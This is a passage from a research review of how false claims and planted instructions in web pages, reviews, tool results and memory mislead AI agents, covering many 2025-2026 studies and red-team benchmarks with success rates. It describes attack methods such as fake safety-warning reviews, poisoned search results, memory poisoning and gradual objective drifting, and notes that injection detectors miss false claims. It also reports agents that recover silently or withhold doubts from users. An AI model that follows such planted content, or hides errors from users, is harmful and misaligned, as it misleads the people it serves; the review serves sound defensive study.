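Jia and colleagues reran Qwen3-8B several times from each point where it had just read an injection. With thinking off, 91% of the variation in outcomes was between starting points, and only 9% was between reruns from the same point. The context at the moment of reading therefore largely determined whether the agent would later obey. With thinking on, the share between starting points fell to 62%, so more depended on what the agent wrote after reading the injection. The layout test used the model with thinking off, and an injection's closeness to the end may matter less, or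 differently, for an agent that reasons first.

### Commands are not claims

All of these experiments inject instructions. One attacker goal in the workflow tasks is to make the agent falsely record that a named engineer caused a fault. But the planted text is an instruction to write this down, and the agent can follow it without believing the claim.

Timing might affect the false closure notice differently from an instruction. An agent can obey an instruction as soon as it reads it, but the notice matters when the agent decides whether to book. If the notice appeared at step two, the agent might read seven more pages before deciding. At step nine, the agent would decide soon after reading it, so a late step could be more dangerous for a claim than it seems to be for a command. But by then the agent would also have read a timetable and other pages that contradict the notice. Such pages usually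 don't contradict an instruction to forward an email, because a ferry timetable has no bearing on whether the email should be sent.

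## Can false claims redirect an agent without giving it any instruction?

False claims can redirect agents without giving them any instruction. In direct comparisons, they have worked about as well as planted instructions, or better. Research agents have also been much more likely to adopt a false conclusion when it reached them just before they wrote their reports, while agents don't appear more likely to obey an instruction they meet late in a task.

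### Why a filter for commands misses a false claim

Many defences against indirect prompt injection look for text that gives the agent orders. Schlichtkrull argues that such a filter can't stop a lie, because a false claim can have exactly the same wording as a true one. For example, a ticket seller's website might promise a partial refund after the trip. The promise is useful information for an agent comparing fares if the seller pays the refund, but an attack if the seller never does.

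Agents still need to learn from what they read, so Schlichtkrull proposes using methods from automated fact-checking to help them decide which claims to believe.

Schlichtkrull classifies these attacks along four axes:

- *Intentionality* is whether anyone meant to deceive, and whom. It runs from rumours that nobody designed to mislead, through satire and ordinary disinformation, to "botbait", which people write specifically to fool AI agents.
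- *Memory exploitation* is whether the attack leaves something in the agent's memory that affects a later decision.
- *Desired result* is what the attacker wants. The agent might take an action itself, persuade its user to take one, or help with another attack.
- *Specificity* is how narrow the target is, from any agent that visits a page to one particular agent.

The false ferry notice would count as disinformation, because somebody wrote it to mislead passengers. It doesn't depend on stored memories, it is meant to change a booking, and it could affect any agent that opens the page. If the notice were just left over from last winter, nobody would have meant to deceive, but the agent would face the same problem. None of the axes covers how late in its task an agent reads the claim.

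Schlichtkrull tested how easily models pass on such material by giving 19 of them misleading documents that a research agent had supposedly found, and asking whether to include each one in a summary for the user. The 60 cases covered subjects such as charity, finance and healthcare. On average the models included 88.6% of the documents, from 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.3% for three other models.

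These rates probably overstate how readily the models believed what they read. The models had nothing to check the documents against, and the test had no matching set of honest documents. A model that included everything relevant would look as vulnerable as one that believed a false claim.

### Claims compared with commands

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested claims and directives on the same web pages. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked recommendations, such as the top five restaurants in a city, and gave the models saved pages to base them on. They edited one page to promote a chosen business, leaving the other pages and their order unchanged. Some edits made claims about how good the business was, and others were directives telling the model how to rank it.

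Their measure, normalised rank gain, is

(rank before − best rank after) / (L − 1),

where L is the length of the list the user asked for. A business missing from the list gets rank L + 1, and the researchers limit the score to between −1 and 1. In a list of five, moving from fifth to third scores 2/4 = 0.5. Moving from off the list to first would score 5/4, which the limit reduces to 1. Moving from off the list to second also scores 1, so a perfect score doesn't always mean first place.

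In visible page text, the mean gain was 0.958 for claims and 0.208 for directives, with 12 trials of each. The business came first in 10 of the trials with claims and 2 of those with directives. It never came first in 160 runs with unedited pages, so ordinary variation in the model's answers is unlikely to explain these results.

The 12 trials are a very small sample, and they were not independent, since they consisted of three kinds of edit, each tried once on two questions with two models. They are therefore better evidence that claims had an advantage than of how large it was. Claims also did better in less visible parts of the page, by 0.562 to 0.146 in one comparison and 0.500 to 0.375 in another, with four to 12 trials in each group.

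The scores also use the best rank from up to 20 attempts at each edit, so they reflect what a persistent attacker might achieve, not the average effect of a single false sentence. When Caville and colleagues reran the successful edits in fresh sessions, the business ranked first 80.5% of the time.

The gap may exist because developers have trained models to distrust commands in outside text. Sonnet 5 sometimes described the directives as embedded instructions and identified the page they came from, but it didn't consistently recognise the claims as manipulation.

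Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, found almost no difference between false claims and instructions when nothing filtered the text. They gave models a page of reviews and asked for a recommendation in one of ten travel categories, such as taxi drivers or surf schools, with 50 questions in each. A quarter of the reviews were fakes that reported an invented safety hazard at the real firms and recommended a fictitious firm. The attack counted as successful if the model made the fictitious firm its main choice.

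The false safety warnings succeeded 60.4% of the time, and planted instructions succeeded 66.0% of the time. With no fake reviews, models chose the fictitious firm only 0.7% of the time. Fake reviews that only praised the firm raised that rate to 6.8%, and fake reviews that accused its rivals of unethical conduct raised it to 8.2%. The warnings' success rate ranged from 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

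Like many real reviews, the fake warnings told other travellers which firm to use, but none addressed the agent. This advice alone can't explain the result, since the reviews that only praised the firm rarely worked.

Zendel and colleagues also tested Schlichtkrull's argument about filters, using two injection detectors already in use. ProtectAI's detector let through all of the false warnings and 54% of the planted instructions. Lakera Guard let through 78% and 16%. Multiplying these shares by the success rates without a filter gives

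- ProtectAI: 60.4% for warnings and 35.7% for instructions;
- Lakera Guard: 47.1% for warnings and 10.6% for instructions.

The multiplication assumes that the texts a detector lets through are as persuasive as the ones it blocks, which may not be true. Still, the detectors missed most or all of the false warnings, as one would expect from Schlichtkrull's argument.

The researchers then showed a page with fake reviews to four commercial browser assistants, 20 times for each type of attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the fictitious firm every time after the false warnings and 20% of the time after planted instructions. Perplexity's Comet chose it 60% of the time after the warnings, and OpenAI's Codex browser chose it 20% of the time. Neither ever followed the planted instructions. Brave's assistant chose the firm every time under both attacks.

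### False results from a tool

Anybody can post a review, so an agent has some reason to doubt one. It may have more confidence in the results of its own search tool. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, built Potemkin, a test program that sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. In one set of experiments, agents judged whether real-world claims were true after Potemkin had put false material in one, three or five of ten search results. The researchers measured

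drift rate = wrong verdicts / all verdicts given,

which leaves out runs where the agent declined to give a verdict.

Across five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the error rate was 7.9% with clean results. It rose to 40.2% with one false result in ten, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, so the first false result accounted for most of the increase. The error rate with one false result is more worrying than the rate with five, because a wrong verdict is understandable when half the results are false and the agent has no other source to consult.

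The researchers repeated the test on five newer models, with five of ten results false. The average drift rate was 42.5%, lower than the 58.4% for the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate (26.3%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest (52.4%). None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

Zhan and colleagues also gave agents hedged and confident versions of the same claims to test whether confident wording makes a false claim more convincing. The wording made almost no difference for false claims. Agents made mistakes on 43.1% of the hedged versions and 45.7% of the confident ones. For true claims, the error rate was 14.5% with hedged wording and 6.8% with confident wording.

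The researchers conclude that agents penalise honest expressions of uncertainty, but the published percentages correspond to only about 70 verdicts in each condition. On true claims, agents made ten errors in one condition and five in the other, which is weak evidence for a general tendency. On false claims, they made 31 and 32. A sample this small could miss a moderate effect, but the result does not support the idea that a false claim needs confident wording to succeed.

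In other Potemkin experiments, agents got stuck following references between invented research papers. Following these references wastes an agent's time whether or not it believes the papers' claims, so those results aren't evidence for or against persuasion.

### Claims the agent cannot check

Park, Choi and Nam (2026) report in *Poisoned Playbooks* that false claims are most dangerous when the agent has no way to check them. They gave computer-security agents articles that each contained a false technical claim. The agents almost always rejected a claim that the files they had contradicted. When only the model's background knowledge could settle the matter, whether the agent accepted the claim depended on the model. When neither the files nor background knowledge could settle it, agents nearly always accepted the claim.

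Some of this pattern comes from how the claims were classified, because in a test on real software flaws, Park and colleagues decided how checkable each claim was partly from whether agents had accepted it. The broad finding still makes sense, since even a very capable model can't compare a claim with evidence it doesn't have.

A much simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an item after planting a wrong code in the conversation. When the model had no way to check the code, it gave the wrong one in 57 of 60 trials where it appeared in a tool result, and in all 60 where it appeared as plain text in the same message. In an earlier run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a wrong code.

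The earlier run also had different instructions, so the checking tool may not explain the whole difference. In the 60-trial tests, the model had no evidence that the code was wrong, and following the only relevant record was a reasonable way to complete the task, so it was not necessarily being gullible. Bronder concludes that the experiment found no sign that tool results have more authority than plain text.

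Evidence from agents that can check claims is also encouraging. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), each task involved a claim that was either true or contradicted by exactly one record. When the claim was false, 27 earlier agents took the wrong action in under a third of runs if the task stated the claim, and in about two thirds if it didn't. Stating the claim seems to have given them something to verify. The newest models usually opened the relevant records and never acted on a false claim.

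If the ferry operator publishes a live list of sailings, the agent can check the closure notice against it. If the harbour's website is the only source of current information, a stronger model might do no better than a weaker one. Even a checkable claim could mislead the agent if it arrived after the agent had stopped checking.

### Does it matter when the agent meets the claim?

Zendel and colleagues moved the false safety warnings to the top, middle or bottom of the review page, using the same 500 questions each time.

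| Model | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.2% | 77.0% | 82.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 51.0% | 44.2% | 46.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 13.0% | 17.4% |

The warnings worked best at the top on all three models and worst in the middle, a shallow U-shaped curve that slightly favours early text. Guo and colleagues' planted instructions, by contrast, worked best at the end of a source. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the contrast may have nothing to do with the difference between claims and commands. Still, the warning results give no reason to expect that a false claim works better at the end of a page.

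In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of late-context persuasion in a working agent. They studied agents that search for information over many steps and then write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and created documents supporting it. They tested two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, and counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. On average, 54.7% of reports did so when just one of these documents was added, compared with none when no such documents were added.

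Agents adopted the false conclusion in 85.5% of reports when the false material arrived just before they wrote the report, compared with 44.2% when it arrived during research and 40.5% when it arrived before research began. At the latest stage, the rate was between 77% and 94% for all six combinations of program and model. The material's position in a list of search results hardly mattered, with rates of 66.2% at the front and 64.5% at the back.

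This is strong evidence that a false claim can do more harm at a late step, at least in this kind of research. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research has a chance to challenge or displace an early falsehood. The evidence doesn't show that agents trust late text more because it is late. WebThinker's results fit Zhu and colleagues' explanation. It adopted far fewer false conclusions than DeerFlow when the material arrived at the start (27.7% against 53.3%), but slightly more when the material arrived just before writing (87.7% against 83.3%).

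A simple calculation shows how the effect could arise without any recency bias. Suppose that whenever a false document was still among the agent's working material at the writing stage, the agent adopted its conclusion 85.5% of the time. If early documents lasted that long in only 47% of runs, the adoption rate for early material would be

0.47 × 85.5% ≈ 40%,

almost exactly the rate the researchers observed. The 47% is an assumption chosen to fit, and the study's timing results don't tell us whether it is right. The distinction matters in practice, because moving the text around would do little for an agent whose real problem is that it has no steps left for checking.

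The agents seem to have made these mistakes even though they could recognise the falsehoods. Before the experiment, the researchers asked the three underlying models to verify each document with a search tool, and all three classified every document as misleading. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) similarly describes agents that sometimes question a tool's result, and even mention the correct value, but still give the user the corrupted answer.

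The table shows what each study of false claims varied.

| Study | Claim or command | Confident or hedged wording | Position or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlichtkrull | No | No | No |
| Caville and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zendel and colleagues | Yes | No | Place on the page |
| Zhan and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Park and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Bronder | No | No | Only together with message type |
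| Zhu and colleagues | No | No | Place in search results and stage of research |

Zhu and colleagues also varied the apparent authority and style of the false documents, but only one factor at a time. None of these studies varied the claim, its confidence and its position together in a working agent, so the idea that a confident false claim is especially persuasive near the end of a task is an inference from separate experiments.

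The effects of confident wording and late placement may not add up. Confident wording made almost no difference to false claims in Zhan and colleagues' test, but it might matter more to an agent that is about to act and has stopped looking for evidence. Or an agent that has already gathered good evidence might be less likely to accept a contradicting claim if it is worded very confidently. To find out, researchers would need to give the same agent hedged and confident versions of one claim, each at an early and a late step, and see whether the wording makes a bigger difference late.

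## Does a false claim change what an agent does, and does the agent recover?

A false claim can change an agent's *stated belief*, its *behaviour*, and the *final result* of its task. After reading the false closure notice, the ferry agent might write in its notes that the route is closed (stated belief), stop comparing sailings and look at flights instead (behaviour), and tell the traveller that no boats are running (final result). If the notice only delays the agent and it still books the boat, its stated belief and behaviour have changed but the result has not.

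Flip rates in conversation measure only changes in a model's answers, and the comparisons of false claims with directives mostly counted final results. To find out whether a claim misled an agent that later recovered, researchers have to follow the agent's steps between reading the claim and reaching the final result.

### What a model says and what it does

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both stated beliefs and behaviour. They asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas, safety questions and political issues, then asked again after each model had debated another model, faced its attempts at persuasion, read long texts or done its own research. To measure behaviour, they gave the model a task and a choice of tools or actions that each implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant would count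 as support for veganism.

| Model and activity | Stated belief changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

When another model argued with it, GPT-5 changed its statements more than its actions, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4. Asking an agent what it believes is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does. These are raw before-and-after changes, and some would probably have happened if the researchers had asked the same questions twice with no argument in between. Most of the questions had no correct answer, so a change was not necessarily a mistake.

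When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 over two to ten rounds, most of the change in their stated beliefs came in the first two rounds, but their behaviour kept shifting as the conversation went on. A test that stopped after two rounds would have missed much of that shift.

An agent's stated beliefs could also drift gradually as it reads, without anyone trying to persuade it and without a single decisive false claim. Geng and colleagues gave four models about 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of political writing. More reading generally produced a larger change in stated beliefs when the texts were conservative, but any change from progressive texts usually came early. The experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its timing, because a longer session contains both more text and later text.

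### Persuasion before an unrelated task

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, tested whether persuading an agent on one subject changes how it works on another. They used three small, older models: GPT-4.1 nano, Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent first gave its opinion on a controversy such as university tenure, then read one persuasive sentence for the opposite view. It said whether it now agreed, put the view in its own words and gave a consideration it would apply in future. Then it started an unrelated coding or web research task.

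In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the researchers compared agents that had changed their stated opinion with agents that hadn't. The average differences in behaviour were small and not statistically significant, and their direction varied between models.

They got a clearer result when they skipped the conversation and opened the task message with a statement that the agent held a certain belief. These agents made 26.9% fewer searches and visited 16.9% fewer different pages than agents told to stay neutral. The statement also told the agent to act consistently with the belief, so it was partly an instruction.

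The latest version, from October 2026, treats that result as a side experiment and mainly compares a persuasive conversation with a neutral one. Web research took 56% longer after the persuasive conversation and covered 16.3% more websites. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that persuasion went with less activity. The averages for each starting condition help explain the difference.

| What came before the web research task | Searches | Different pages visited |
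|---|---:|---:|
| No added conversation or statement | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Neutral conversation | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Persuasive conversation | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Statement telling the agent to stay neutral | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Statement telling the agent it holds the belief | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The "neutral" conditions also changed how agents behaved. The neutral conversation shortened the average run from 83 to 61 seconds, which accounts for much of the 56% difference. The neutral statement raised the number of searches by 73%. Agents given the belief statement searched less than those given the neutral one, but more than agents given no statement. So the 26.9% figure does not show that holding a belief makes an agent search less than it normally would.

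Whether the agent changed its mind also made little difference to how many searches it ran. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 3.2 searches after changing its stated opinion and 3.0 after keeping it. The conversation itself seems to have mattered more than whether the agent accepted its conclusion.

The effect on final results was small. A model graded the finished reports from 1 to 5. Compared with reports from agents that had no conversation, overall scores were 0.20 points lower when the agent had changed its opinion and 0.10 points lower when it had a conversation but kept its opinion. The study covered only five tasks of each kind, so these differences may not carry over to other work.

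The experiment counts against a simple recency account, in which text loses influence as newer text follows it. The belief statement came before every search result, but the number of searches still depended on its content. Early text can therefore keep affecting an agent for the rest of its task.

The design doesn't test whether early persuasion works better than late persuasion. The February version describes the conversation as persuasion during the task, although it ended before the task began. The belief statement came slightly later than the conversation, directly above the instructions. Neither was placed just before the agent finished, so we don't know what effect the same text would have had there. Zhu and colleagues tested that position and found that false material did the most harm there. But the false conclusions they used were about the question the agent was researching, while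 an opinion on university tenure gives an agent no reason to change its report on something else.

### Right answers with no mention of the error

A false claim can mislead an agent for a few steps without spoiling the result. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper listed on the website of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, researchers started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. In each of 3,175 trials, they replaced one tool output that the agent had relied on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. The trials covered three models and six kinds of replacement.

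The agent still gave the right final answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. In 54.8% of judged runs it did so without saying that the earlier evidence was wrong. The outcomes were therefore

- right, with the error acknowledged: 32.7%;
- right, with no mention of the error: 54.8%;
- wrong: 12.5%.

Nearly two thirds of the right answers included no acknowledgement. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually failed to notice fluently written evidence that was wrong.

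This is good news for an agent that meets one false statement among honest sources. However, the rate may overstate how well agents recover, because every run started from a question the agent had already answered correctly. HotpotQA is also old and based on Wikipedia, so the models may have known some answers without any documents and never believed the false claim, in which case a correct final answer doesn't show recovery.

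When an agent recovers silently, it is also hard to tell why it recovered. Say the ferry agent reads the false notice at step three, finds the Saturday sailing on the operator's page at step four, and books it without comment. It may have compared the two pages and decided that the operator was more reliable, or it may have followed the page it read last. In the second case, it would have gone wrong if the pages had come in the opposite order. Because the accurate tool outputs in this experiment came after the false one, an agent with a strong recency bias could have scored very well.

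If the agent says nothing, the traveller doesn't learn that one of the pages is false, and nobody reports it to the harbour. The notice also stays in the agent's context, where it could affect a later decision about the return trip.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a bad tool result and whether they recovered from it. Six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, worked through 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In some runs a tool returned an explicit error, and in others it returned a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They reported problems in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had changed nothing, partly because the tools sometimes produced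 real errors. Compared with that baseline, wrong values raised the rate by 32 points, about half the increase from explicit errors.

Recovery is hard to measure because an agent can act differently each time it runs. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the files, bookings and other records exactly as the same model had left them in a run without a fault. But two runs without a fault matched only 63.3% of the time, and the recovery rate after a wrong value was within this ordinary variation.

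The wrong values usually arrived around the second step, so Kraishan's results, like those on HotpotQA, concern early errors that leave time to recover.

### Checking a source and correcting a conclusion

Agents that look for another source don't always change their conclusions. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked ten agents from their first sight of a false claim to their final recommendation. The agents searched for products in a copy of the web with about 72,000 real pages and 770 pages promoting invented brands. The false pages contained no instructions to the agent. Bi and colleagues cite a real case from March 2026, in which a televised consumer investigation posted fake reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker and several chatbots then recommended it.

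They recorded whether the agent saw an invented brand, treated it as a candidate, checked it, and recommended it. Under their strict definition, an agent had checked a brand only if it searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that wasn't part of the attack. Even calling the product "worth considering" counted as a recommendation.

With a standard prompt, agents that saw an invented brand made a strict check about 2% of the time. A prompt that warned them to be cautious raised this to about 17%. The researchers also varied how well supported the false claim appeared, without changing the claim itself. The table shows the results with the cautious prompt.

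| Presentation of the false claim | Made a strict check | Recommended the brand | Checked after adopting the brand | Of these, recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare assertion | 17.1% | 28.6% | 11 runs | 9 |
| Within ordinary-looking content | 17.1% | 36.3% | 9 runs | 6 |
| With apparent supporting evidence | 17.2% | 38.6% | 3 runs | 2 |

Agents checked equally often in all three cases but recommended the brand more often when it appeared to have more support, so less checking can't explain the extra failures. The prompt still lowered the simple average of the ten models' failure rates, from 43% to 29% for bare assertions and from 51% to 39% for the claims with the most apparent support.

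Bi and colleagues conclude that the cautious prompt rarely turns checking into recovery. Their counts suggest a slightly different problem, which is that very few agents went back to check after adopting the brand. Those that did usually recovered, in 17 of 23 runs (74%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 54% to 87%). The true number of runs with such a check could be higher, because the researchers could see that an agent had adopted a brand only if it said so before its final answer, and the logs for GPT-5.6 Sol contain no such text.

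For the ferry agent, this would mean that the risky moment comes after it has written "route closed" in its notes and moved on to flights. A check could still find the operator's page then, but the agent is much less likely to make one than it was before.

*DRNOISE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in research agents that had to find an answer in a collection containing misleading evidence. Adding that evidence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 48 percentage points. Agents that adopted the false answer had searched for less time and covered fewer of the relevant records. The false answer may have led them to stop early, or agents that were going to stop early anyway may have been easier to mislead.

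Searching in several rounds seems to protect agents. Bi and colleagues compared it with giving Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B the top pages all at once and asking for an immediate answer. Both models recommended invented brands less often when they could search and open pages, but they were only slightly better, if at all, at identifying what was wrong with the false evidence. This resembles silent recovery, because the agent reaches a better answer without showing that it has recognised the falsehood.

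Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Turning on explicit reasoning lowered the same two models' rate of recommending invented brands by 9 to 20 percentage points. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models noticed tool failures 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, with no clear effect on recovery. The results may differ because a shopping agent has several sources to reason about, while an agent with a single plausible number has little to compare it with.

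### When a false claim prompts a check

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that stating a falsehood can also make an agent less likely to act on it. In one of their tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty. When the folder held one item, the tool's result showed this. The table gives the share of runs in which the 27 earlier agents went ahead on tasks of this kind.

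| | Folder really empty | Folder holds one item |
|---|---:|---:|
| User makes no claim | 83% | 67% |
| User says it is empty | 95% | 28% |

The claim made agents better at telling the two cases apart, widening the gap from 16 points to 67. It did not make them more cautious in general, since they went ahead more often when it was true. When it was false, they opened the folder's contents roughly three times as often. Zhao and colleagues controlled which requests included the claim, so the claim caused the difference.

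A claim about something other than the record the agent was about to change had the opposite effect. In a second set of tasks, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight reservation under a given name, and the search result showed one reservation but gave a total of two. Eighteen earlier agents went ahead with the cancellation in 65% of runs, and in 78% when the user added that there was only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check claims about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records unless they can see those records. This explanation is uncertain because the two sets of tasks also differ in wording and subject.

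The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scored perfectly on these false claims, much better than the results with invented brands. But these tasks were easier, because the false claim came from the user and the tool supplied a reliable record that contradicted it. The agent didn't have to work out which of two web pages to believe. For the ferry agent, the equivalent would be a traveller who says "I have no other bookings that day" while the booking system lists one. With the false closure notice, the error comes from the tool output itself.

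Earlier agents also tended not to mention their doubts. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible, 12 of 13 agents went ahead in some runs despite a count showing a second matching record. Mentioning the second record would have given the user a chance to undo the mistake, but 11 of the 12 agents told the user about it in no more than half of those runs.

The newest models were cautious only when they had some sign that there was more to see. When a search returned only the first of two matching reservations, with no sign of the other, they cancelled the one they saw in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated shop, where they added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person asking for help. When the shop's lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, the two newest models they tested there changed that customer's account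 in about one in five conversations.

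## How often do current agents give way in realistic red-team tests?

In a red-team test, researchers attack a system under roughly normal working conditions to find its weaknesses. Such tests are better at showing how often attacks succeed than why, because many things vary at once. In recent tests of agents, the success rate ranges from zero to more than 90%. Some of that range reflects differences between models, but much of it depends on how many tries the attacker gets and what the researchers count as success.

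### One click on a copied website

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. Each agent had one of 18 ordinary tasks, three per site, such as looking up the details of a calendar event. The researchers planted text in places that outsiders can normally edit, such as posts and event details, to persuade the agent to click a button or link to another site. They paired each of 35 versions of the text with every task, which made 630 combinations per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked.

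| Model | Completed normal tasks | Clicked | 95% margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% | ±2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% | ±2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% | ±3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% | ±3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% | ±3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% | ±3.9 |

Across all 3,780 runs, agents clicked 948 times, or 25%. All six models came out in 2025, so these rates are now history.

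Korgul and colleagues suggest that the models that stick to their tasks best are also the hardest to exploit. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fit this pattern, but Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest click rate and completed only 22% of normal tasks. It may have resisted the planted text, or it may often have failed to do anything useful. A conditional success rate would help distinguish these explanations.

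The margins are also too narrow for predicting how agents would do on other tasks. They are calculated as if the 630 runs were independent, but the runs share 18 tasks. At the extreme, if all 35 texts had the same result on any given task, GPT-5's margin would be about ±15 points. The real uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases, so I wouldn't conclude anything from the gap between 27% and 30%.

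Different persuasion styles worked best on different models, so a model's overall rate depends partly on which styles the researchers included. A different mix could change how the models rank in the table.

Counting clicks makes the tests easier to score, because a program can check for a click and the researchers don't have to decide whether an agent that started a harmful task but didn't finish it was refusing or incompetent. Korgul and colleagues also argue that the click is the critical moment, because the attacker controls everything the agent reads on the next page. They cite a 2025 demonstration in which planted text sent OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, to an outside site that extracted private data.

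But TRAP doesn't measure what happens after the click. An agent that clicked, noticed that the new page was unrelated to its task and went straight back would count the same as one that typed in a password. TRAP measures task completion only in separate runs without attacks, so its results don't show how many agents clicked and still completed the user's task.

The measure also misses harm that doesn't require a click. In 639 runs (about 17%), the agent encountered the planted text and then reached the 35-step limit without finishing its task. A false closure notice needs no link, so an agent could score perfectly on TRAP and still believe one.

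### Attacks spread over many steps

TRAP plants one piece of text and waits for one action. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested attacks that develop over several steps, with the attacker adjusting to what the agent does. Their benchmark has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. It covers five types of attack, but in two of them the attacker is the agent's own user. The other three work through material the agent reads:

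- *Objective drifting* gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, an agent told to buy cheap products reads product pages that promote other priorities.
- *Task injection* gets the agent to do the attacker's task alongside the user's.
- *Memory poisoning* leaves false information in the agent's stored memory, where it can affect a later task.

The table also includes a conventional attack that uses a single fixed instruction.

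| Model | Single instruction | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% |

GPT-5.1 is the most instructive row. It almost never obeyed the single instruction, but its objective drifted in nearly three quarters of cases. A developer who had tested it only with planted commands would have had no warning of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise never gave way to either kind of injected task and was much weaker against poisoned memories. (The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall average of 69.9% across the five types of attack, but its five published rates average 60.2%.)

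Jiang and colleagues conclude that gradual attacks are more effective than direct ones, but other differences between the attacks may have contributed to the result. The direct attack was a single instruction with fixed wording, while the gradual attack could adapt its wording to the agent's responses and had several chances to succeed.

They also found that success rose with the number of turns the attacker was allowed. For task injection on GPT-4o, it reached about 80% at five turns. This could look like evidence that agents become easier to persuade later in a task, but extra tries are enough to produce it. If GPT-4o had the same 27% chance of giving way at every turn, the share of attacks that had succeeded by the fifth would be

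1 − 0.73⁵ ≈ 79%.

A test of lateness would need to give the attacker one try and vary only when it came.

Jiang and colleagues tested a defence that bears on what the agent reads last. They repeated the user's request at every round, so it stayed close to the newest material. This lowered the rate of objective drifting in all six models, from 73.7% to 31.0% for GPT-5.1 and from 79.2% to 51.7% for GPT-4o. It was less reliable against task injection, where GPT-5.1's rate barely changed (21.5% to 20.8%) and Qwen-3's rose slightly.

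One plausible reason is that a drifting objective competes with the user's request, whereas an injected task is added to it. An agent can reread "book the Saturday ferry", book it, and still send the attacker's email. The improvement against drifting is consistent with a recency effect, but repetition also gives the agent more copies of the request. Earlier experiments found that repetition alone can make a claim more influential.

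### Tests built from ordinary agent benchmarks

Developers regularly release harder benchmarks of what agents can do, but security tests tend to lag behind. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts ordinary benchmarks into injection tests. It starts with 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks: AppWorld (a personal assistant using everyday apps), VitaBench (customer service for deliveries and travel) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). After quality checks, the final set has 183 attacks on 107 tasks.

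The researchers decide what counts as an attack by looking at who owns each piece of text and what that person is entitled to influence. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications, so changing that description doesn't count as an injection. A line in the same CV stating that HR has approved the hire does count, because an applicant has no authority to approve anything. Strangers whose text the agent happens to come across have no role in the task, so any malicious aim they have counts as an attack.

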